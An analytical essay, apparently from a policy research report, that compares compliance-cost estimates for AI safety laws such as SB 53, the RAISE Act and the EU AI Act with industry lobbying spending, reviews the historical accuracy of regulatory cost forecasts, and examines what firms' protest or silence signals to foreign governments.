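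Researchers still cite both figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses them to explain why companies might look for loopholes in the Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) uses them to argue that only software can keep up with AI rules. Both papers put "up to" or "as much as" in front of the numbers, but neither repeats the condition about existing practice, and what the 17 percent is a share of changes from one citation to the next.

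| Where the figure appears | What it is 17 percent of |
|---|---|
| CEPS, explaining its own study | Investment in a high-risk system, by a company that meets none of the requirements already |
| The Center for Data Innovation, as CEPS quotes it | All AI spending |
| Yew and colleagues | Development costs of "affected AI efforts" |
| Marino and Lane | The total expense of an AI system |

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, also still repeats the larger claim in its title, and puts the initial costs for a 50-person company at between €320,000 and €600,000.

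The 17 percent estimate doesn't measure costs for frontier developers, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It is much larger than The Future Society's range mainly because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A €330,000 quality management system is 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion model but could exceed the entire budget for a small company's product.

### How the estimates compare with spending on opposition

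Take the highest estimate of the hours under the RAISE Act and the highest wage in the California costing:

2,810 hours × $100.61 = about $283,000

For a company just over the amended act's threshold of $500 million in revenue, a compliance cost of $283,000 is 0.06 percent of a year's revenue. Even if the company gave all of the work to a law firm charging $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 0.6 percent. These figures are rough because the hours were estimated for the act's earlier text.

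Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter regulation, spent about $8 million against Bores in one primary, which is 28 times the estimated first-year compliance cost for one company.

The comparison is less dramatic for the whole industry over ten years. Suppose the act covers the five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers, and each spends 2,810 hours on compliance in the first year and 1,600 in each of the next nine. Together they would pay about $8.7 million, slightly more than the network spent on the primary.

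But donors rarely spend close to the full value of what is at stake. In the 2000 elections, even the oil and gas industry gave only about 2 cents for every dollar of subsidies it received. At that rate, $8 million would imply a stake of around $400 million. Most of the campaign's donors are also not companies that have to comply. Either the estimates miss most of the cost, or the donors wanted something other than to avoid the paperwork.

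### What could explain the gap

Rinehart's estimate of hours leaves out payments to outside testers, new security systems and changes to the model itself. The Future Society priced some of these and still arrived at less than €1.5 million per model, so the missing items would have to be very expensive to close a gap of hundreds of millions. Companies could show how large the omitted costs are by publishing time records and invoices for their first year under SB 53. If they are large, the strongest complaints should also be about the duties that require engineering work and come from the companies that would have to do it.

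A short delay can cost more than all of the paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, holding it back for two weeks costs about $38 million, or 136 times the $283,000 for paperwork. The loss would be smaller if customers simply bought the model two weeks later. A company worried about delay would be expected to oppose clauses that can hold up a release and hardly mind reports that it files afterward. Outsiders could look for models released later in a state with the rule than elsewhere, but this would not detect delays by a developer that releases everywhere at once.

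The maximum fine under the amended RAISE Act is $3 million for a repeat violation. With a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the expected cost is $300,000, about the same as the cost of the hours. Under the version that the legislature passed, the expected cost would be $3 million at the same odds. Lawsuits could cost far more, because an injured person's lawyers might use a company's published safety plan as evidence that it broke its own rules. Comparing two bills with the same paperwork, only one of which lets people sue, would isolate the effect of lawsuit risk. Opposition should be much stronger to the bill that allows lawsuits.

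If all 50 states passed their own versions and each required separate work, one company's first-year cost would be about $14 million. If the states copied each other's text, the extra cost would be close to zero. A company worried about repeating this work should welcome a bill that copies an existing law, and should accept a federal rule as strict as the state rules it replaces. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits the first prediction.

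A company that fears precedent would oppose strict federal rules as well as strict state ones, and would fight hardest against the first law of its kind. Leading the Future's call for a federal framework is consistent with both this fear and concern about differing state rules. Its reaction to a federal bill as strict as the RAISE Act would help distinguish the two motives.

Some donors may oppose AI regulation on principle, or enjoy political influence, and would spend the same amount whatever the rule cost. Their spending should not change when a bill gets milder, and should depend more on how rich they are than on what they own. It would also continue if they sold their stakes in AI companies, which would be the clearest of these three tests but is the least likely to happen.

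New York had already softened the act by the time of the primary, so avoiding the ban on dangerous releases or the larger fines could not have been the main reason for the campaign against Bores. Delay and fines could still have played a part if the network chose its target while the older text was in force. Otherwise, the $8 million was probably about precedent, rules elsewhere or ideology. An estimate of hours and wages would not include any of these, however carefully it was made.

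## Cost forecasts compared with later costs

Forecasts of the hours and fees that AI rules require are small compared with what opponents spend fighting the rules, possibly because the forecasts are too low. It is too early to check most of them, but regulators have forecast the costs of environmental and workplace rules since the 1970s, and researchers have gone back to estimate what some of those rules cost after firms complied. Even these ex post estimates are partly guesses, because nobody can observe what firms would have spent without the rules.

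### Regulators' forecasts

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three. A forecast generally counted as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it.

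In a 1999 working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, which covered 25 rules, the EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, for six rules and underestimated it for another six. Their forecasts of total cost were often too high because firms cut less pollution than expected, so those rules cost the public less but also had smaller benefits.

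Companies can spend less than forecast on a rule because they do not fully comply with it. OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, appears to be an example. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend $93 million on equipment and $34 million a year on running costs. A later study found that the three had spent between $5 million and $7 million in 1977. Harrington and colleagues attribute the low spending mainly to incomplete compliance, and they found that the unit cost was higher than OSHA had forecast. Goodstein and Hodges, writing in The American Prospect, list the rule among the cases where a forecast was far too high.

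Other forecasts were too high because people found cheaper ways to comply. When officials set a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

Regulators also change rules after estimating their cost. The EPA forecast that its 1986 ban on the pesticide dinoseb would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let many of them use another pesticide, paraquat, and they saved about $400,000 a year, although the extra paraquat did environmental damage of its own. Later changes to the RAISE Act's rules could likewise make Rinehart's estimate of their cost inaccurate.

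Another source of error, according to Harrington and colleagues, is that companies complain when a forecast is too low but have no reason to complain when it is too high. Regulators therefore correct underestimates more often than overestimates. The trade associations applied this kind of pressure when they called the Commerce Department's 5,000-hour estimate too low.

These comparisons cover only the costs that regulators try to forecast, mostly equipment and running costs. The forecasts almost never include managers' time, disrupted production or innovation that a rule discourages.

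### Industry's forecasts and the acid rain program

Companies' forecasts have a worse record than regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten surveys of past forecasts. One, from 1980, compared industry and EPA forecasts of equipment costs for the same five rules. Industry overestimated the cost of four, and the EPA overestimated three. Another survey found that the EPA predicted increases in vehicle and fuel prices from its rules more accurately than industry did. Goodstein and Hodges report that in 1993 carmakers expected limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in air conditioners to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. By 1997 the estimated cost was $40 to $400.

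The best-known case is the US acid rain program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulfur dioxide from power plants. Plants had to hold a permit for each ton they emitted and could trade the permits. During the debate, the president of the utility Southern Company cited a forecast by the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, that the bill would cost electricity customers $5.5 billion a year at first and $7.1 billion by 2000. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation*, the White House budget office estimated in 2003 that the program had cost between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion a year. The industry's initial figure was three to five times that estimate. Part of the gap may come from differences between the bill the institute studied and the law Congress passed.

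The EPA's forecast of the acid rain program's cost was much better than the industry's. Goodstein and Hodges made it look far too high by comparing the permit prices that the EPA and industry had expected, $750 and $1,500 a ton, with the actual price of about $100 in 1997. But a permit's price reflects the cost of removing the last ton, not the average ton, and a larger supply of permits than expected had pushed the price down. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) found in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* that the few available estimates of the total cost are not vastly different from the EPA's forecast. The acid rain program is therefore good evidence that an industry exaggerated costs, but weak evidence that regulators did.

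Several things made the program cheaper than the industry had expected. Railroad deregulation cut the price of low-sulfur coal from the western states. Engineers had thought older boilers could burn a mix with at most 5 percent low-sulfur coal, but some could burn a mix with 40 percent. The scrubbers that clean a plant's exhaust removed about 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide, rather than the expected 80 to 85 percent. Forecasters also got the baseline wrong, because about two million tons of the reductions would have happened without the program.

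Companies have a reason to exaggerate, but some of their high forecasts are honest. A company has little reason to work out the cheapest way to obey a rule that may never pass, so its analyst may quote the price of existing equipment. Harrington and colleagues add that lobbying can delay a rule for years, which gives firms time to find cheaper methods. The original forecast might have been about right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

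### Forecasts that were too low

Some rules cost more than regulators expected. Harrington and colleagues note that the rule requiring a third brake light on American cars cost about twice the official forecast.

Regulators can also underestimate costs by counting on technology that does not arrive. In 2010 the EPA set rules requiring fuel companies to use more renewable fuel. It expected large supplies of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, and forecast that the ethanol requirement would save money because gasoline would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. According to Fraas and colleagues, much less of this ethanol became available than the EPA had expected, so companies turned to imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel. Gasoline and ethanol prices also stayed close, which left little room for the expected savings.

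AI safety rules could have a similar problem if they depend on immature methods. If too few qualified auditors exist when the Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, fees could be well above forecasts based on today's prices. But developers could also lower the cost by using their own models to automate much of the testing and paperwork.

### Whether regulators' forecasts are biased

The surveys that Simpson reviewed all found more overestimates than underestimates, and the average forecast was usually well above the measured cost. Simpson argued that neither finding proves that forecasts are biased, meaning wrong on average in one direction. If that is right, these findings alone do not justify reducing every new forecast.

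Suppose regulators forecast that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine turn out to cost $80 million each, and one costs $280 million. The forecasts were too high for nine rules but right on average. Real costs probably have this skewed pattern because a rule's total cost is the cost per firm multiplied by the number of firms, and occasionally both turn out high, which makes the total very large.

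Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost is also misleading, even when costs are not skewed. Suppose a rule is forecast to cost $100 million and is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. The forecast is right on average, but it is 2 times the actual cost in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second. The average of the two ratios is 1.33, which makes an unbiased forecast look 33 percent too high.

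Simpson tested for bias by fitting a line through the forecast and measured costs of 18 rules from four countries. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. The slope was 0.95 and the line passed close to zero, so Simpson found no evidence of bias. The sample was small, and Simpson cautioned in the published version (2015) that such a result is not a strong argument that forecasts are unbiased.

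Individual forecasts were still very inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the measured cost to 11 times it. If the highest estimate of first-year compliance under the RAISE Act, $283,000 for one company, were as far off as the worst of these forecasts, the true cost would be between $25,000 and $1.4 million. Even $1.4 million is about a sixth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores in one primary. Ordinary forecasting error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between compliance costs and political spending, though 18 mostly environmental rules may be a poor guide to AI. Costs that the RAISE Act estimate was not meant to cover are a better explanation.

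### How firms complied in unexpected ways

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules to find out why forecasts and results differed. Under ten of the rules, firms complied differently than the EPA had expected. The EPA had misjudged the baseline for eight and had failed to account properly for new technology in six.

Some of the surprises arose because forecasters treated each factory as if it decided alone. The EPA expected most car plants to meet a 2004 rule on paint fumes by installing equipment to clean their exhaust. Carmakers instead negotiated with their suppliers for cleaner paint and used it across all their plants, which also reduced their administrative costs. Some paper mills responded to a rule on bleaching by cutting their production of bleached paper.

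AI developers could similarly respond to rules in ways that forecasters don't expect. For example, a company might keep a risky model for internal use instead of releasing it, which would reduce its paperwork but could cost it far more in lost sales than it saved.

Only a few of the 28 studies provided evidence on a rule's total cost, and eight of the 13 rules had only one study each. Researchers learned most about power plants, because government agencies collect detailed data on each plant's equipment, emissions and operating costs. Similar data on AI developers would have to cover at least staff time, testing costs and release decisions.

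### Data protection law and delayed models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018, has a longer record than any AI law. It has burdened AI developers partly by delaying their releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States.

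The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and withheld releases mainly to regulation, and data protection law was the main regulatory barrier. The biggest difficulty was training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video seemed to face more trouble than text models. These attributions are tentative because they rely on public sources, and a company that blames regulation for a delay may be trying to get the rules changed.

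The longest gap for a leading model was 71 days, during which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked as the most capable model but Europeans could not use its web version. Businesses could build on it from the start. Meta had the largest share of releases that were late or missing in the EU, at about 26 percent, which is consistent with its complaints about European rules.

The burden lasted for years but has shrunk. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The researchers suggest that the burden shrank because companies built up their compliance departments and regulators clarified how the law applied to language models. If so, the cost of a new rule in its first year or two would be a poor guide to its later cost.

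The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, but companies delayed fewer models in the UK. The researchers think EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain it. A forecast based only on the wording of the two laws would have missed the difference in delays.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is only weak evidence that complying with the Act costs little, because its duties for general-purpose AI applied for just ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

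### What developers have done since the AI rules began

The clearest change since SB 53 took effect is in what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the rules caused some of this work, but not how much was due to SB 53 and how much to the EU's rules. The institute, which favors stronger regulation, also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

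At least two developers appear to have written a separate document for legal compliance. According to TensorFeed, a less established source than the others here, Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. A second document takes staff time, but it may also weaken the law's effect, because the fines for ignoring its compliance framework give a company a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

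In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, agrees with Wiener's office that the state rules that became law mirror industry practice. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that found the act very expensive would be unlikely to ask for more safeguards. But OpenAI made the request in the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, when it had good reason to want to look responsible.

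In Europe, some developers seem to have spent little on compliance because they did little to comply. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that after this duty began, OpenAI and Google still released new models with only very brief descriptions of the data. When enforcement started in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many of the published summaries were incomplete. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version.

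As with the coke ovens, low spending under these conditions would not show that the duty is cheap. A full summary could be costly, particularly if it helped copyright holders sue. The cost will become clearer if the Commission starts fining providers for incomplete summaries.

No one can estimate the actual cost of SB 53's first full year until 2027, and the Commission has been able to enforce the GPAI duties for only four months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, lists choices that California makes at this stage, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. These choices could change the cost of the act, so a measurement of the first year could be out of date soon after publication.

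Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators plan the later study when they adopt a rule, including which data to collect. SB 53 requires developers to report on risks and incidents, but not on compliance spending. Unless California asks for staff hours and testing costs separately, researchers will depend on what developers choose to disclose, and those that want a lighter rule will have a reason to disclose the highest figures.

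## What firms' opposition tells a foreign government

Company records may eventually show what SB 53 cost, but a foreign government is unlikely to see them, though it has good reason to want the answer. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues that countries and companies will cut more corners on safety if they cannot tell whether their competitors are taking precautions, and it lists domestic regulation as one source of evidence, along with inspections and other kinds of verification. A rival that sees a new safety rule has to decide whether the government that made it is worried about AI or only wants to look worried. The industry's complaints are public, so the rival could treat them as a clue.

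### Compliance and depth

Whether companies obey a rule may be a poor measure of how costly it is for them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained the problem for treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Other scholars had found that countries usually keep their agreements even without the threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that countries choose which agreements to make, and mostly make ones that require little of them.

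They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few in either. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse can avoid mistakes by playing easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts from the count unless she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces.

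The equivalent of difficulty for a treaty is depth, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues cite research concluding that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement, reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned.

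AI rules have the same problem. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so they could all comply fully even if the law changed nothing. Most of the large developers signed the EU Code of Practice, but only after the drafters had softened it.

An agreement's depth is also hard to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the situation when states signed or the trend beforehand, and call both estimates crude. The START treaty's cut of about 40 percent in Soviet and American warheads looks deep, but the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so earlier Soviet behavior is a doubtful baseline.

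Enforcement is another clue, because the more an agreement demands, the more a state can gain by breaking it, so deeper agreements need heavier punishment. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A 5 percent cut will hold if each country answers cheating with two rounds of retaliation. Even with endless retaliation, the deepest cut that will hold is about 37 percent.

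A foreign government could compare a rule's maximum fine with what a company would save by disobeying. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that stood to lose $38 million from a two-week delay would not wait two weeks to avoid that fine, unless it also feared for its reputation. If every developer obeys a rule with fines this small, the rule probably requires little of them. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of yearly sales could get companies to obey a much more demanding rule, if the Commission is willing to impose such fines.

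### What protest and silence are worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign analyst sees a 50 percent chance that a new rule substantially constrains firms. The analyst believes that firms protest loudly against 90 percent of rules that do and 60 percent of weak ones. Weak rules attract protest too because complaining takes little effort and firms worry about precedent. The table shows what the analyst should expect from 100 such rules.

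| | Firms protest | Firms stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bite | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Weak rules | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Share that bite | 60% | 20% | 50% |

The estimated chance that a rule is costly rises from 50 to 60 percent if firms protest and falls to 20 percent if they stay silent. Silence changes the estimate three times as much because it is unusual, particularly when a rule is costly. Wiener said that opposition shows a bill is doing something, but with these numbers opposition is only weak evidence of that.

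A government learns little from the number of companies that protest, because companies coordinate. Google and Microsoft sent the drafters of the EU Code identical wording, and trade associations write on behalf of many members. Five protests would raise the estimate to 88 percent if the companies decided independently whether to protest, with the same probabilities, but if one association prompted all five, the estimate should stay at 60 percent, the same as after one protest.

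Silence is weaker evidence that a rule is not costly when some firms expect the rule to hurt their rivals more. Suppose that, for this reason, firms protest against only 70 percent of costly rules. Protest now raises the estimated probability that a rule is costly to 54 percent and silence lowers it to 43 percent, so the analyst learns almost nothing from either. Open support, such as Anthropic's for SB 53, can mislead for the same reason.

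A lack of opposition can also mislead when firms already do what a rule requires. The rule may still constrain companies later, including ones that do not exist yet and so cannot object. The rival government also wants to know both how much the rule constrains firms and how concerned the government that adopted it is. A government that is sincerely worried about AI might well begin by making the industry's best practices compulsory, and few companies would object.

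### Costs to firms and costs to the government

A rule is a costly signal from a government only if the government itself loses something by adopting it. Even certainty that the rule imposes real costs on companies would not establish that. The companies' costs and the government's losses are connected when the industry is powerful, because a politician who overrides it may lose donations, allies or the next election.

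Some evidence suggests that foreign officials respond when leaders take political risks at home. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Cold War cases in which Soviet leaders tried to reassure the United States through arms control, troop reductions and steps to calm a crisis. American policymakers believed the signals when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position by going against important domestic groups, such as the military or members of the elite. A burden that leaders could pass on to the population was not enough. Governments seldom publish how they interpret a rival's domestic politics, so it is hard to know whether any now treat AI companies' complaints as evidence of such a risk.

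By Bowen's standard, the American state laws are weak signals. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that the large developers fought hardest, and Hochul had the ban on dangerous releases removed from the RAISE Act. Both governors avoided most of the political damage. An AI company can also harm a governor much less than the Soviet military could harm a Soviet leader.

The political damage a government suffers from overriding companies' objections depends on whether the companies are domestic or foreign. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules but not its general-purpose AI (GPAI) duties, the leading developers it overrode were mostly American. This caused European politicians relatively little trouble at home, although it risked a dispute with Washington. A rival government that measured only how much companies complained would miss this difference.

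A foreign government also has to consider which government the firms opposed. California passed SB 53. In the same year, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Firms' opposition to a California bill is therefore weak evidence of what the federal government intends. It is more useful to a rival that fears an accident at a Californian company than to one that fears the American military.

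Rules can also hurt companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Abiri cites legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that China used enforcement against its internet platforms to push them toward technologies such as AI and driverless cars. That would have been costly to the companies, but the aim was industrial policy, not safety. Similarly, a foreign embassy that saw Google's record lobbying in California in 2024 might have attributed it to SB 1047, when most of the money went to fighting the news bills.

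Companies' spending on compliance may reveal more than their complaints do. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* (Urpelainen 2012) models two leaders who plan to cooperate but each fear that the other will back out. When a leader announces cooperation, companies start making expensive changes to prepare, and that money is wasted if the leader backs out. A leader who secretly intended to back out would not want to cause this loss, so the announcement is believable without any further sacrifice by the leader.

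Applied to AI, the model suggests that a rival government should look at whether developers are hiring testers and changing their products in expectation of a joint safety standard. The result depends on competition being intense and the changes being expensive enough. Market imperfections weaken it, unless companies prefer cooperation to the status quo. It also assumes that leaders care about their companies' losses, which would be a poor assumption about a government that wanted to punish those companies.

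### Which worry the rule reflects

In political science, reassurance means trying to convince another state that one's goals are compatible with its own. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe an optimistic version of this view, in which peaceful states can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk sending.

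Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is less optimistic, partly because outsiders often cannot tell which issue is behind an action. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, military power or shipping. The United States cares much more about the last two, so the same action could be alarming or unimportant to it depending on the motive. Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns, since the observer knows neither what the other state wants on an issue nor how much it cares about that issue.

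A government might restrict an AI model because it fears a catastrophe, or because it wants to protect authors, workers, children or a domestic competitor. A rival would learn much about that government's attitude to catastrophic risk only if the motive was fear of a catastrophe. Much of the fight over the EU Code concerned copyright, so a rival that treated all of the industry's protest as a measure of Europe's concern about safety would overestimate that concern.

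Governments also have a reason to encourage this mistake. In Yoder's account, a state that wants to reassure another will present its cooperative actions as motivated by the issues the other state cares about most. A government that passed a rule to protect its publishers would be happy for a rival to see the rule as a precaution against disaster.

Even a state with peaceful intentions may refuse to reassure its rivals by cutting its army, because that would make it more vulnerable to attack. Similarly, a government that is very worried about AI may reject a rule that would slow its own developers, because it fears that a rival would overtake them. A weak rule, or a veto like Newsom's, is therefore poor evidence that a government is not worried about AI.

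Companies appeal to the fear of falling behind in AI. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google also described a global competition that policy would decide. This argument is useful in Washington whatever a rule costs, so it is weak evidence that the rule is costly. It may also alarm officials in Beijing, who could conclude that American companies see themselves in a race with China and expect their government to agree. If the US government then abandons the rule, China may trust it less than if nobody had proposed the rule.

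The kind of cost also matters. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023) argue in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices can affect a reputation for resolve as much as fighting in a past crisis, if the costs resemble those of war and the leader cares a great deal about the choice. They study willingness to fight, but the point about similar costs probably applies to restraint too. A rule that delays releases imposes the same kind of cost as an international agreement to slow AI development, while a rule that requires a form does not, even if companies complain about it just as loudly.

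### Whether the rule will last

A rival also cares about what a government will do later. Patell and Guest give two reasons why present behavior may be a poor guide. A country that gains a decisive advantage from AI would face fewer constraints, so costs that restrain it today might become trivial. Its intentions could also change, because leaders change and because power may change the people who hold it.

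Rules can disappear when the government changes. The Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports, which trade associations opposed in 2024, lost its basis when President Biden's executive order ended. While the order was in force, Brundage had noted that Trump intended to reverse it if elected.

Strong opposition from firms may be a sign that a rule won't last. Research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, summarized in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, found that public polarization in the United States reduces foreign trust whichever party is in power. The surveys concerned American reliability, including on nuclear weapons, so the result may not carry over to AI rules. If it does, protest is a sign that a rule constrains firms but also that it is less likely to last. Suppose protest puts the chance that a rule constrains firms at 60 percent, as in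 the example above, and a contested rule has an even chance of surviving the next election. The chance that it does both is then 30 percent.

Domestic rules have one advantage over promises to a foreign government, because they have supporters at home who would object to a repeal even if no foreign government did. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders for breaking assurances to another country less than for failing to carry out threats, or not at all. Supporters of a safety rule want it for their own protection, and some of them, such as the donors to Public First, spend heavily on elections.

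### Staged, hidden and missing protest

A government that knows a rival treats protest as evidence can ask friendly companies to complain. Suppose governments arrange protests against half of the weak rules that companies would otherwise not have protested. In the earlier example, protest would then raise the estimate only to 53 percent. Silence would lower it to 33 percent instead of 20, because fewer weak rules would go unprotested.

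Staging industry opposition is risky because legislators and voters also hear the complaints and may turn against the rule. A government usually wants foreign governments to believe a rule costs firms a lot, but it wants people at home to believe the opposite. Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying existing commitments, which may calm legislators but leads foreign readers to think the law demands little of firms.

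A foreign analyst who reads only the companies' own statements will also miss real objections that developers made in private or through a trade association.

Some observers may not believe that AI companies are independent of their government. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Someone with this view could see a dispute between an AI company and its government as staged. Public agreement might convince them more than opposition would, and CSET suggests that compatible messages from government and industry can make AI commitments more credible. But an observer would also expect firms to agree to a rule that requires nothing new of them.

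Comparing countries is hardest where companies rarely criticize the government in public. Suppose that in such a country firms protest against 10 percent of rules that constrain them and 2 percent of weak ones. A protest would raise the estimated probability that a rule constrains firms from 50 to 83 percent. Silence would lower it only to 48 percent, because companies there are silent about nearly everything. An American analyst who interpreted that silence using the probabilities from the earlier example would lower the estimate to 20 percent and wrongly conclude that the other country's rules were probably for show.

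Each country therefore needs its own probabilities, which an analyst can estimate only from rules whose burden on companies is already known. A country that publishes little about its companies may have few such rules. Officials would then have to rely more on evidence that does not depend on free speech, such as fines the government has collected or models companies have withheld. Brundage's proposals include international inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report false claims about safety, but whistleblowers would face the greatest danger in the countries where companies are least free to complain.
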